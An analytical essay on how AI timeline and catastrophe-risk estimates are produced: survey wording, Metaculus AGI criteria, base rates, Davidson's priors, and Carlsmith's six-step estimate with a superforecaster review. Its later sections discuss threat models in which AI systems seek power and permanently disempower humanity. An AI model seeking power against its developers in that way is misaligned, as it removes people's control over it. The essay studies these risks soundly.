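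Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers only about capability, using two questions. The first, answered by 1,714 people, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, answered by 774, was about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

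The combined forecast gave full automation an even chance by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for HLMI. This gap is odd, because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar gap. The combined forecast of its 352 researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, but full automation an even chance only after 122 years.

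Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, respondents had to think about automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. Some may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date AI researchers expect should also explain why they chose it over 2116.

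Asking for a year rather than a probability also changed the answer. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI in 17 years (roughly 2040), and the second group's in 34 years (roughly 2057). Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 date.

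The survey meets the standard on wording better than most AI estimates do, since its organisers varied the questions and published how the answers differed. Most forecasters answer only one version of a question, so nobody knows how much a different wording would change their answers. The survey does worse on resolution, because it names no judge and no test for "every task", and people could disagree for years about whether HLMI had arrived.

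Later accounts have made the definitions less clear. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also used the initials HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". That required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues correctly define HLMI in their summary as outperforming humans at every task. Later they use an older survey's definition, the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and wrongly attach the 2047 date to it. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which respondents to that question were told to ignore. An auditor should therefore take definitions from the questionnaire.

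The AGI question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is easier to resolve because it depends on a majority vote of the panelists, which anyone could count. But it requires panelists to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology, and a similar question was misreported in 2025. The organisers had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each of three scenarios best matched reality. They first reported the answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) drew attention to the question's wording, the organisers corrected their report and the announcement post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two readings are very different, since someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will pick the rapid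 scenario would give almost no chance to a majority picking it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates of AI risk refer to at least four kinds of event, and some estimates combine them.

| Event | What it covers | Estimates that refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies, or nearly everyone: the tournament's threshold was fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament: 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (experts) by 2100. Hubinger: over 10% within a decade |
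| Mass death | More than 10% of people die within five years | Tournament: 2.13% (superforecasters) and 12% (experts) by 2100. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Permanent loss of control | AI systems hold power that people cannot take back, though people may survive | Christiano: about 20% for an AI takeover |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses most of its potential, through extinction or in some other way | Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10%, by 2070. Christiano: about 50%, from any cause |
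| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Extinction, or a loss of control about as bad | Grace and colleagues: 5% (median) |

Mass death and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. The death of a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by taking permanent control without killing anyone. The definition affects estimates even when the same people answer. The superforecasters' estimate for mass death was more than five times their estimate for extinction.

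Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of their risk question. Some respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, rather than from AI advances in general. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general wording. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with a mean of 20.5% for the loss-of-control wording and 15.7% for the general one. Perhaps the estimates were higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

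A further question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" effects such as human extinction. This is lower than the 16.2%, even though assuming that HLMI would exist might be expected to raise the figure. It may have been lower because respondents also had to assign probability to good outcomes.

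### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of the answer format comes from an experiment run alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose main results were later published in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

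The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Either version could have biased the answers. Asking for a percentage encourages people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, while giving examples such as lightning deaths and presidents encourages them to choose very small numbers. The result suggests that most of these people had no settled probability in mind, but it doesn't show that the true risk is tiny.

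The experiment's implications for experts are less clear. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed that it would be smaller, but replied that even a far smaller effect could change estimates a thousandfold. The employee's argument is reasonable, but the follow-up tested neither experts nor superforecasters. Organisers of an expert panel could easily settle the question by using percentages with half the panel and odds with the other half.

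### The Metaculus criteria for AGI

Metaculus has tried harder than most to write a question that strangers could resolve. Its main AGI question requires one system to meet four criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, sets out in full. The question was still open in late 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted that any system met them all. Progress on the individual criteria is uneven:

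- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to unmask it and participants can exchange text, images and audio. This appears not to have happened. The best-known passes are from much shorter tests that used only text.
- **Robotics.** Given suitable hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari or something equivalent. There appears to be no public demonstration of this by a system that also meets the other criteria.
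- **Knowledge.** The system must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions covering many subjects. OpenAI reported a score above this for its o1 model in 2024.
- **Programming.** The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS on its first attempt. Current models may well be able to do this, but developers have largely moved on to harder tests, so it is difficult to confirm.

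Even these criteria leave room for dispute. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test as well as a 90% average, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the 90% average. If Metaculus dropped the requirement, people who forecast before and after the change were answering slightly different questions under the same title. The question can also resolve without anyone running the tests, through a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts the author chooses. Two strangers could easily disagree about whether a company's statement was credible.

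The requirement for a single system is easy to overlook. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a central estimate of September 2027. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February that AI had met three of that question's four criteria, leaving only a classic Atari game. But in that count, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, GPT-3 a language test and GPT-4 the SAT, so it doesn't show that any one system met all three criteria. The Turing test criterion also refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". Even precise criteria can become hard to apply if they depend on an institution that closes.

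A system that met all four criteria still might not be what most readers mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict, because an AI that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't assemble the car, and too lax, because no criterion requires the system to pursue a project for weeks or come up with new ideas. The Metaculus date is best read as a forecast of when a system will pass these tests, and people who repeat it as a date for AGI should say what the tests are.

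### Uneven capabilities

One objection is that no wording could fix this problem, because AI improves too unevenly to have a single threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that AI may remain "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and poor at others. They describe an attempt to measure AGI across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. If AI keeps developing unevenly, it could transform some professions years before it matched people at everything, and no single year would clearly mark the arrival of AGI.

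The objection is strongest against definitions that require AI to do everything, because the last and hardest requirement then determines the date. If each of the four Metaculus criteria independently had a 90% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of all four being met by then would be only 66%. Someone who saw only the combined forecast couldn't tell whether AI was lagging in every area or just in robotics.

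But people can still forecast definite events when progress is uneven. They can forecast each capability separately, and they can forecast effects such as employment or economic growth whether or not anyone agrees that AGI exists. Leading AI companies' safety policies similarly require stronger precautions when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not it counts as AGI. The drawback is that readers get several dates instead of one, but for many decisions that is an improvement. For example, a health minister worried about engineered viruses needs to know when AI could help someone make one, which may be well before AI can assemble a model Ferrari.

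## Base rates and the choice of comparable cases

A forecaster can take what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the *inside view*, which works from the mechanism that would bring the event about, or the *outside view*, which starts from a base rate and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case. For example, a couple who want to know how long a new kitchen will take could estimate the days for each job and add them up, or they could ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took. The couple's own estimate will probably be too optimistic because it leaves out delays they haven't thought of, whereas the neighbours' totals already include such delays.

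A base rate needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes it. Every event belongs to many such sets, and they can give very different rates. This is called the reference-class problem. A car insurer could look at all drivers in a customer's city, or only those of the same age, or only those with the same type of car. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the insurer's choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in politics. They quote Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, which no country had ever done. Leaving could count as a failed negotiation, as a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or as a forced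 change of currency.

### Laplace's rule and the date of AGI

AGI has no past occurrences to count, and a forecaster who took that literally would give it a probability of zero forever. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of no success in the next *m* years comes from multiplying the chances of failure in each year:

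(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI. The chance of no AGI in the next ten years is then 71/81, which leaves about a 12% chance of AGI. But someone could argue that the early decades are weak evidence about today's methods, and start counting in 2012, when the deep learning boom began. With only 14 years without AGI, the chance of no AGI in the next ten years falls to 15/25, which leaves a 40% chance of AGI. Both start dates are defensible, and the rule does not specify which to use.

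The choice of time unit can also change the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *n* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *m* years is 1/(1 + *m*/*n*), which gives the seismologists a 50% chance of an earthquake. For AGI, the formula changes the two answers only slightly, to 12.5% and 42%, so the start date remains the bigger problem. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula, like the original, is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

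Ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once, so there is good reason to expect a low chance of AGI in the first year of research, but Laplace's rule of succession gives even odds. Applied from 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. Restarting the count in 2012 would have given the same chance of AGI by 2022.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to correct this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and the fact that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036. The answer is a starting point (a "prior") that a forecaster can adjust for evidence about AI progress.

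Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a figure drawn from history. If that figure is 1/*k*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + *k*). As the summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, explains, Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

- **Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields.** Such fields have often reached them within decades. In 1927 nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how it relates to proteins. Davidson thought this class justified at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years of effort, and gave it the most weight, while admitting that the examples were picked from successes.
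- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Davidson counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. This class suggests at most a 9% chance of AGI by 2036.
- **Other exciting technologies now in development.** Forecasting success for all of them would imply far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. This also suggests a ceiling of 9%.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** The time they took to resolve suggests 6%. Davidson found this class the least informative, because proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

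The base rate of transformative technologies depends heavily on what one counts. Two in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years. But Davidson assumed that such changes are more likely in years when technology improves faster. With that assumption, the same two events gave a chance of between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 for 1957.

Davidson settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would have picked about 1 in 300. A low figure makes the start date much less important. Applying the formula to the ten years after 2026 gives these probabilities of AGI:

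| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so the number of decades they count hardly changes their estimate. By the same reasoning, the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is still far away. Davidson found that this failure alone could not justify a probability below 5% for AGI by 2036. Anyone who gives a lower probability needs another reason, such as having thought from the outset that AGI would be extremely hard.

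The unit of trial makes more difference. Switching from years to months has no real effect in Davidson's framework, because a shorter trial gets a smaller chance of success. Switching from years to researchers or computing power does have an effect, because both have grown quickly. Davidson treated 4% growth in the number of researchers, a typical year's growth for a scientific field, as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which makes nearly three trials a year. For computing power, one trial was a 20% increase. These are the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

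| Unit of trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with a start date of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The higher columns also assume faster growth in researchers and computing power. Davidson averaged over the different versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Davidson acknowledged setting the weights by intuition.

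A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report, called the method "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection and found that models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence gave a similar yearly chance of success, within a factor of two, after a few decades. This fairly answers the worry that research isn't a series of identical attempts, but it doesn't show that anyone can know the first-trial chance. When each calendar year counts as a trial, Davidson's preferred range for that chance gives answers from 1.5% to 9%.

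The larger limitation is that Davidson chose to ignore how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the framework's near-term probabilities too high, since AI was nowhere near AGI. Progress has since been faster than most forecasts predicted, so the omission now probably makes them too low. Davidson never meant the 8% as a complete forecast, and quoting it as one in 2026 would be a mistake. But an auditor can see exactly which past cases it came from and recalculate it with others, which is impossible for most timelines.

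### Comparable cases for a catastrophe

Davidson's classes concern when AGI will arrive. For the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, people have proposed quite different comparisons.

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, looked at wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters. Since 1500, 11 of them have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also gives a rate of 0.2% a year for disasters that kill at least 10%. None of the 11 was that deadly (the worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%), so Steinhardt extrapolated the 0.2% from a statistical pattern in which disasters ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists disasters from more than 2,200 years, and only two killed more than 10%, the Plague of Justinian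 and the Black Death. Counting those directly gives a rate of about 0.09% a year, less than half the extrapolated rate, though records of earlier disasters are probably incomplete.

These rates cover every cause, and no industrial or technological accident appears on the list. Steinhardt infers that being a new technology can't by itself put AI far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Accidents and past technologies therefore both suggest a low probability, but how low depends on which technologies are counted. If AI is the third transformative technology, and neither of the first two caused human extinction, Laplace's rule puts the chance that AI will at 1 in 4. If AI is instead the latest of a thousand inventions, the rule gives about 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both classes because they think neither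 past transformations nor past accidents are evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Extinctions of other species give the lowest base rates. The fossil record suggests roughly one extinction per species per million years, or 0.01% per century. The rate was higher between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when about 34% of mammal species disappeared, compared with an expected 4%. That still averages only about 0.1% per century. Humans are unusual in this class because they live on every continent and can plan their own defence. They are also the first species that could build its own successor, so the fossil record can't include examples of that danger.

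People who worry about AI often compare it to a narrower class of cases, encounters between groups of unequal power. Humans probably caused most of those mammal extinctions outside Eurasia. Among species weighing more than a tonne, 79% died out. European colonisation of the Americas was another such encounter, though disease killed more people than war did. Steinhardt argues that AI resembles the forces behind past catastrophes because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, and may seek power.

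This class points to a high probability, but it includes milder cases. Only 5% of the larger mammal species died out in southern Africa and Arabia, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Choosing this class assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that AI will be stronger than us and have aims that conflict with ours. People also design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like.

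Past predictions of human extinction favor a lower estimate of AI risk, because all of them have failed. But that record is less informative than it seems, because if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. The failures justify suspicion of people who predict the end of the world without good evidence, but they can't settle whether a particular mechanism would work. That requires examining the mechanism itself, as Manhattan Project physicists did when they calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Failed predictions are more useful for assessing timelines, because people have been here to see earlier predicted dates for AGI pass.

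A forecaster free to choose among these classes could support almost any P(doom). Averaging them, as Davidson did for AGI, would make the choice visible, but the estimate would depend on the weights.

### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of the classes is good enough. Their argument has six steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a justification that reasonable sceptics could accept.
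2. A forecaster can try to justify a probability in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgment.
3. Induction is accurate only to the extent that the process behind the future event resembles the process behind the past ones. Coin tosses resemble one another almost perfectly, car accidents fairly well, and political crises less well.
4. Extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past closely enough to yield a number.
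5. No theory fills the gap. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, which no one can model in that way.
6. Personal judgment needs past cases or a theory to draw on. Without either, a probability is a guess.

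They add that a forecaster's record on other questions can't fill the gap either, and conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Their argument therefore depends mostly on how bad the fit is in the fourth step. It is persuasive about extinction as a whole but less persuasive about its parts. They name the possibility of developing superintelligent AI as one of the two central uncertainties and say that the proposed classes provide no information about it. But Davidson's classes give some evidence of how long ambitious technologies take, even if the resulting range is wide. There is no comparable record for loss of control over an AI more capable than people.

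Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament study by Karger and colleagues, replied that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments have to judge whether a conflict could turn nuclear. Hickman argued that forecasts are useful partly because people revise them as evidence arrives. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

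The example shows that forecasters can do well on an event that many commentators thought unlikely. But invasions have many precedents, and troops were gathering at the border. The equivalent evidence for AI is harder to identify, and people who disagree about the risk may also disagree about which events should change their minds. Hickman saw some value in finding that out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% might agree that an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would be a bad sign, but differ in how much it would surprise them.

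Hickman also argued that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting below the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The same objection applies to any confident low estimate, because if no set of past cases can justify 10%, none can justify 0.01% either.

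Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof is asymmetric because high estimates are being used to argue for restricting people's freedom. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if someone used them to argue for restrictions. That is a reasonable position on who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is. An auditor checking estimates rather than policies should mark down an unsupported 0.01% as severely as an unsupported 10%.

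Another reader raised a problem that even a perfect reference class would not solve. The base rate for asteroid impacts describes what happens if nobody intervenes, so a government can use it to estimate what it would gain by acting. Climate scientists can similarly project what emissions would be without any policy to reduce them. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. A P(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe, and forecasters seldom say what they assumed.

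### Which estimates state a base rate

Few of the well-known estimates come with a base rate, though Davidson's does. Carlsmith's estimate takes the inside view, since it multiplies the probabilities of the conditions a catastrophe would require. The estimates from Hubinger, Irving and Williams circulated without a reference class. Medians from surveys and crowd platforms can't show a reference class, because each respondent may have used a different one or none.

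The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are the most interesting case, because starting from base rates is part of what made superforecasters successful on other questions. Their written rationales don't support treating their median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 as the outside view's estimate, as is sometimes done. One team called a catastrophe very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but didn't say in that passage what the rate was. Several teams mentioned AI's history of missed predictions. Many of the other arguments took the inside view, such as that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult when two million live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the rationales and found mostly speculation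 that anyone might offer.

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive don't fully explain the superforecasters' low estimates. Those who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. A base rate for that second forecast would have to measure how often something like AGI destroys the species that built it, and no such record exists. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion didn't change the superforecasters' or the specialists' forecasts much, which isn't surprising if neither group could point to past cases that the other accepted as comparable.

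The superforecasters' estimate for all catastrophes together is easier to check against history. They gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, an event of any kind would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two rates from Steinhardt's data imply about 7% and 14% over the same horizon, so the superforecasters' total is in line with the past, though the match may be a coincidence. Their estimate for AI alone was 2.13%, nearly a quarter of the total, but we can't use the historical rates to judge what AI's share should be.

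## Breaking the risk of catastrophe into steps

A forecaster who can't find past cases comparable to an AI catastrophe may still find evidence about the steps that would lead to one. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown this way because they know more about how a reactor's parts fail than about meltdowns. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and combine them.

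Breaking a risk into steps goes wrong if the steps depend on one another in ways the forecaster overlooks. Suppose a reactor melts down only if two cooling pumps fail in the same year, and each pump fails in 1% of years. If the failures are independent, both fail in one year in 10,000. But if half of each pump's failures come from floods that always disable both, they fail together in about one year in 200, fifty times as often. The forecaster should multiply the chance the first pump fails by the chance the second fails *given that the first has failed*, which here is about 50% rather than 1%.

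Two other problems are common. The list of steps may leave out a route to the same outcome, such as an operator who switches off both pumps by mistake. Multiplying can also make the result look more precise than it is, because six rough guesses can produce an answer with several decimal places.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk comes from Carlsmith's report on systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. These are its six premises, each with the probability that it comes true by 2070 if the earlier ones do:

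1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and hacking. The systems can also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith based this number on forecasts and expert opinion that the report doesn't discuss.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build such systems. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that narrower tools could do the same work.
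3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. Developers don't directly control or understand their systems' objectives. But Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and that testing would expose many problems.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some of these systems seek power after people start using them, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The main reasons for doubt are that smaller incidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.
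5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost control. Carlsmith pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale need not lead to a total loss of control.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of control destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had. Carlsmith admitted not having thought about this premise very much.

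The product is 5.1%, though Carlsmith didn't treat the number as precise. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He also warned that the premises were too vague for a prediction market, and that the people he discussed AI risk with most were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

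In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no reasons and no new probabilities for the premises. Expecting advanced AI sooner can't explain the change alone, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9% if the other probabilities stayed the same. An auditor therefore can't check how he reached the new estimate, as they can with the original 5%.

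### The superforecasters' review

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, agreed to pay $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, for superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one of them answered alone in September 2022, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

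| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | Superforecasters after debate, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
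| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives the chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. They disagreed much more about the chance that such a disaster would grow into an existential catastrophe, which is 38% by Carlsmith's numbers and 2% by the superforecasters' medians.

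Part of this gap comes from the last step, whether permanent rule by AI would be an existential catastrophe. The answer depends partly on what makes a future valuable, which is not a forecasting question, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without that step, the estimates still differ tenfold, with a 5.4% chance of disempowerment on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.

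Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat in response. He hadn't found the reviewers' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he conceded that he would have become more worried if the superforecasters had given higher numbers, so to be consistent, he had to become at least a little less worried when they gave lower ones.

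The estimated risk also depends on the time horizon. In a separate question, the superforecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 and gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their 1% estimate covers only catastrophes by 2070 and accounts for the possibility that AGI is never built.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

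Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that long chains like Carlsmith's tend to produce estimates that are too low, an error he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance, which implies 1.6% overall. After Trump had survived four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets implied 74%.

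Yudkowsky's first explanation, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people don't properly imagine the earlier steps having happened. Silver had probably pictured the later contests as they looked at the outset, rather than asking how strong a candidate Trump must be to have got that far. For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a disaster requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each therefore has a 50% chance of failing at the outset, and multiplying those chances gives a 12.5% chance of disaster. But if the first safeguard fails, control is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. If the second fails too, the chance that the third fails rises to 76%. The correct chance of disaster is the product of 50%, 68%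 and 76%, which is 26%, more than double the first estimate.

The next explanation is that people avoid probabilities near 100% because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a 75% chance of Trump's nomination implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone unwilling to use such high numbers can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Finally, the event may happen by a route that skips some stages.

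Carlsmith tried to limit these problems. He wrote that his probability for high-impact failures was higher because he assumed that alignment had already proved difficult, so he was trying to update at each step. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether he updated enough. To allow for missing routes, he called his 5% a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident. Even with that addition, the estimate covers only power-seeking AI and excludes catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI.

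Reluctance to give high probabilities could have had a larger effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, and the last to 100%, would increase the estimate from 5.1% to 8.7%. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

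The superforecasters' final overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians for each step, but this may not be evidence for the fallacy. In the first round, their overall estimate was only a third of the product. The product of the medians can also differ from the median overall estimate even if every forecaster is consistent. For example, if one forecaster gives two steps 20% and 80%, another gives them 80% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%, the median for each step is 20% and the product of the medians is 4%. The median of the three forecasters' own products is 16%.

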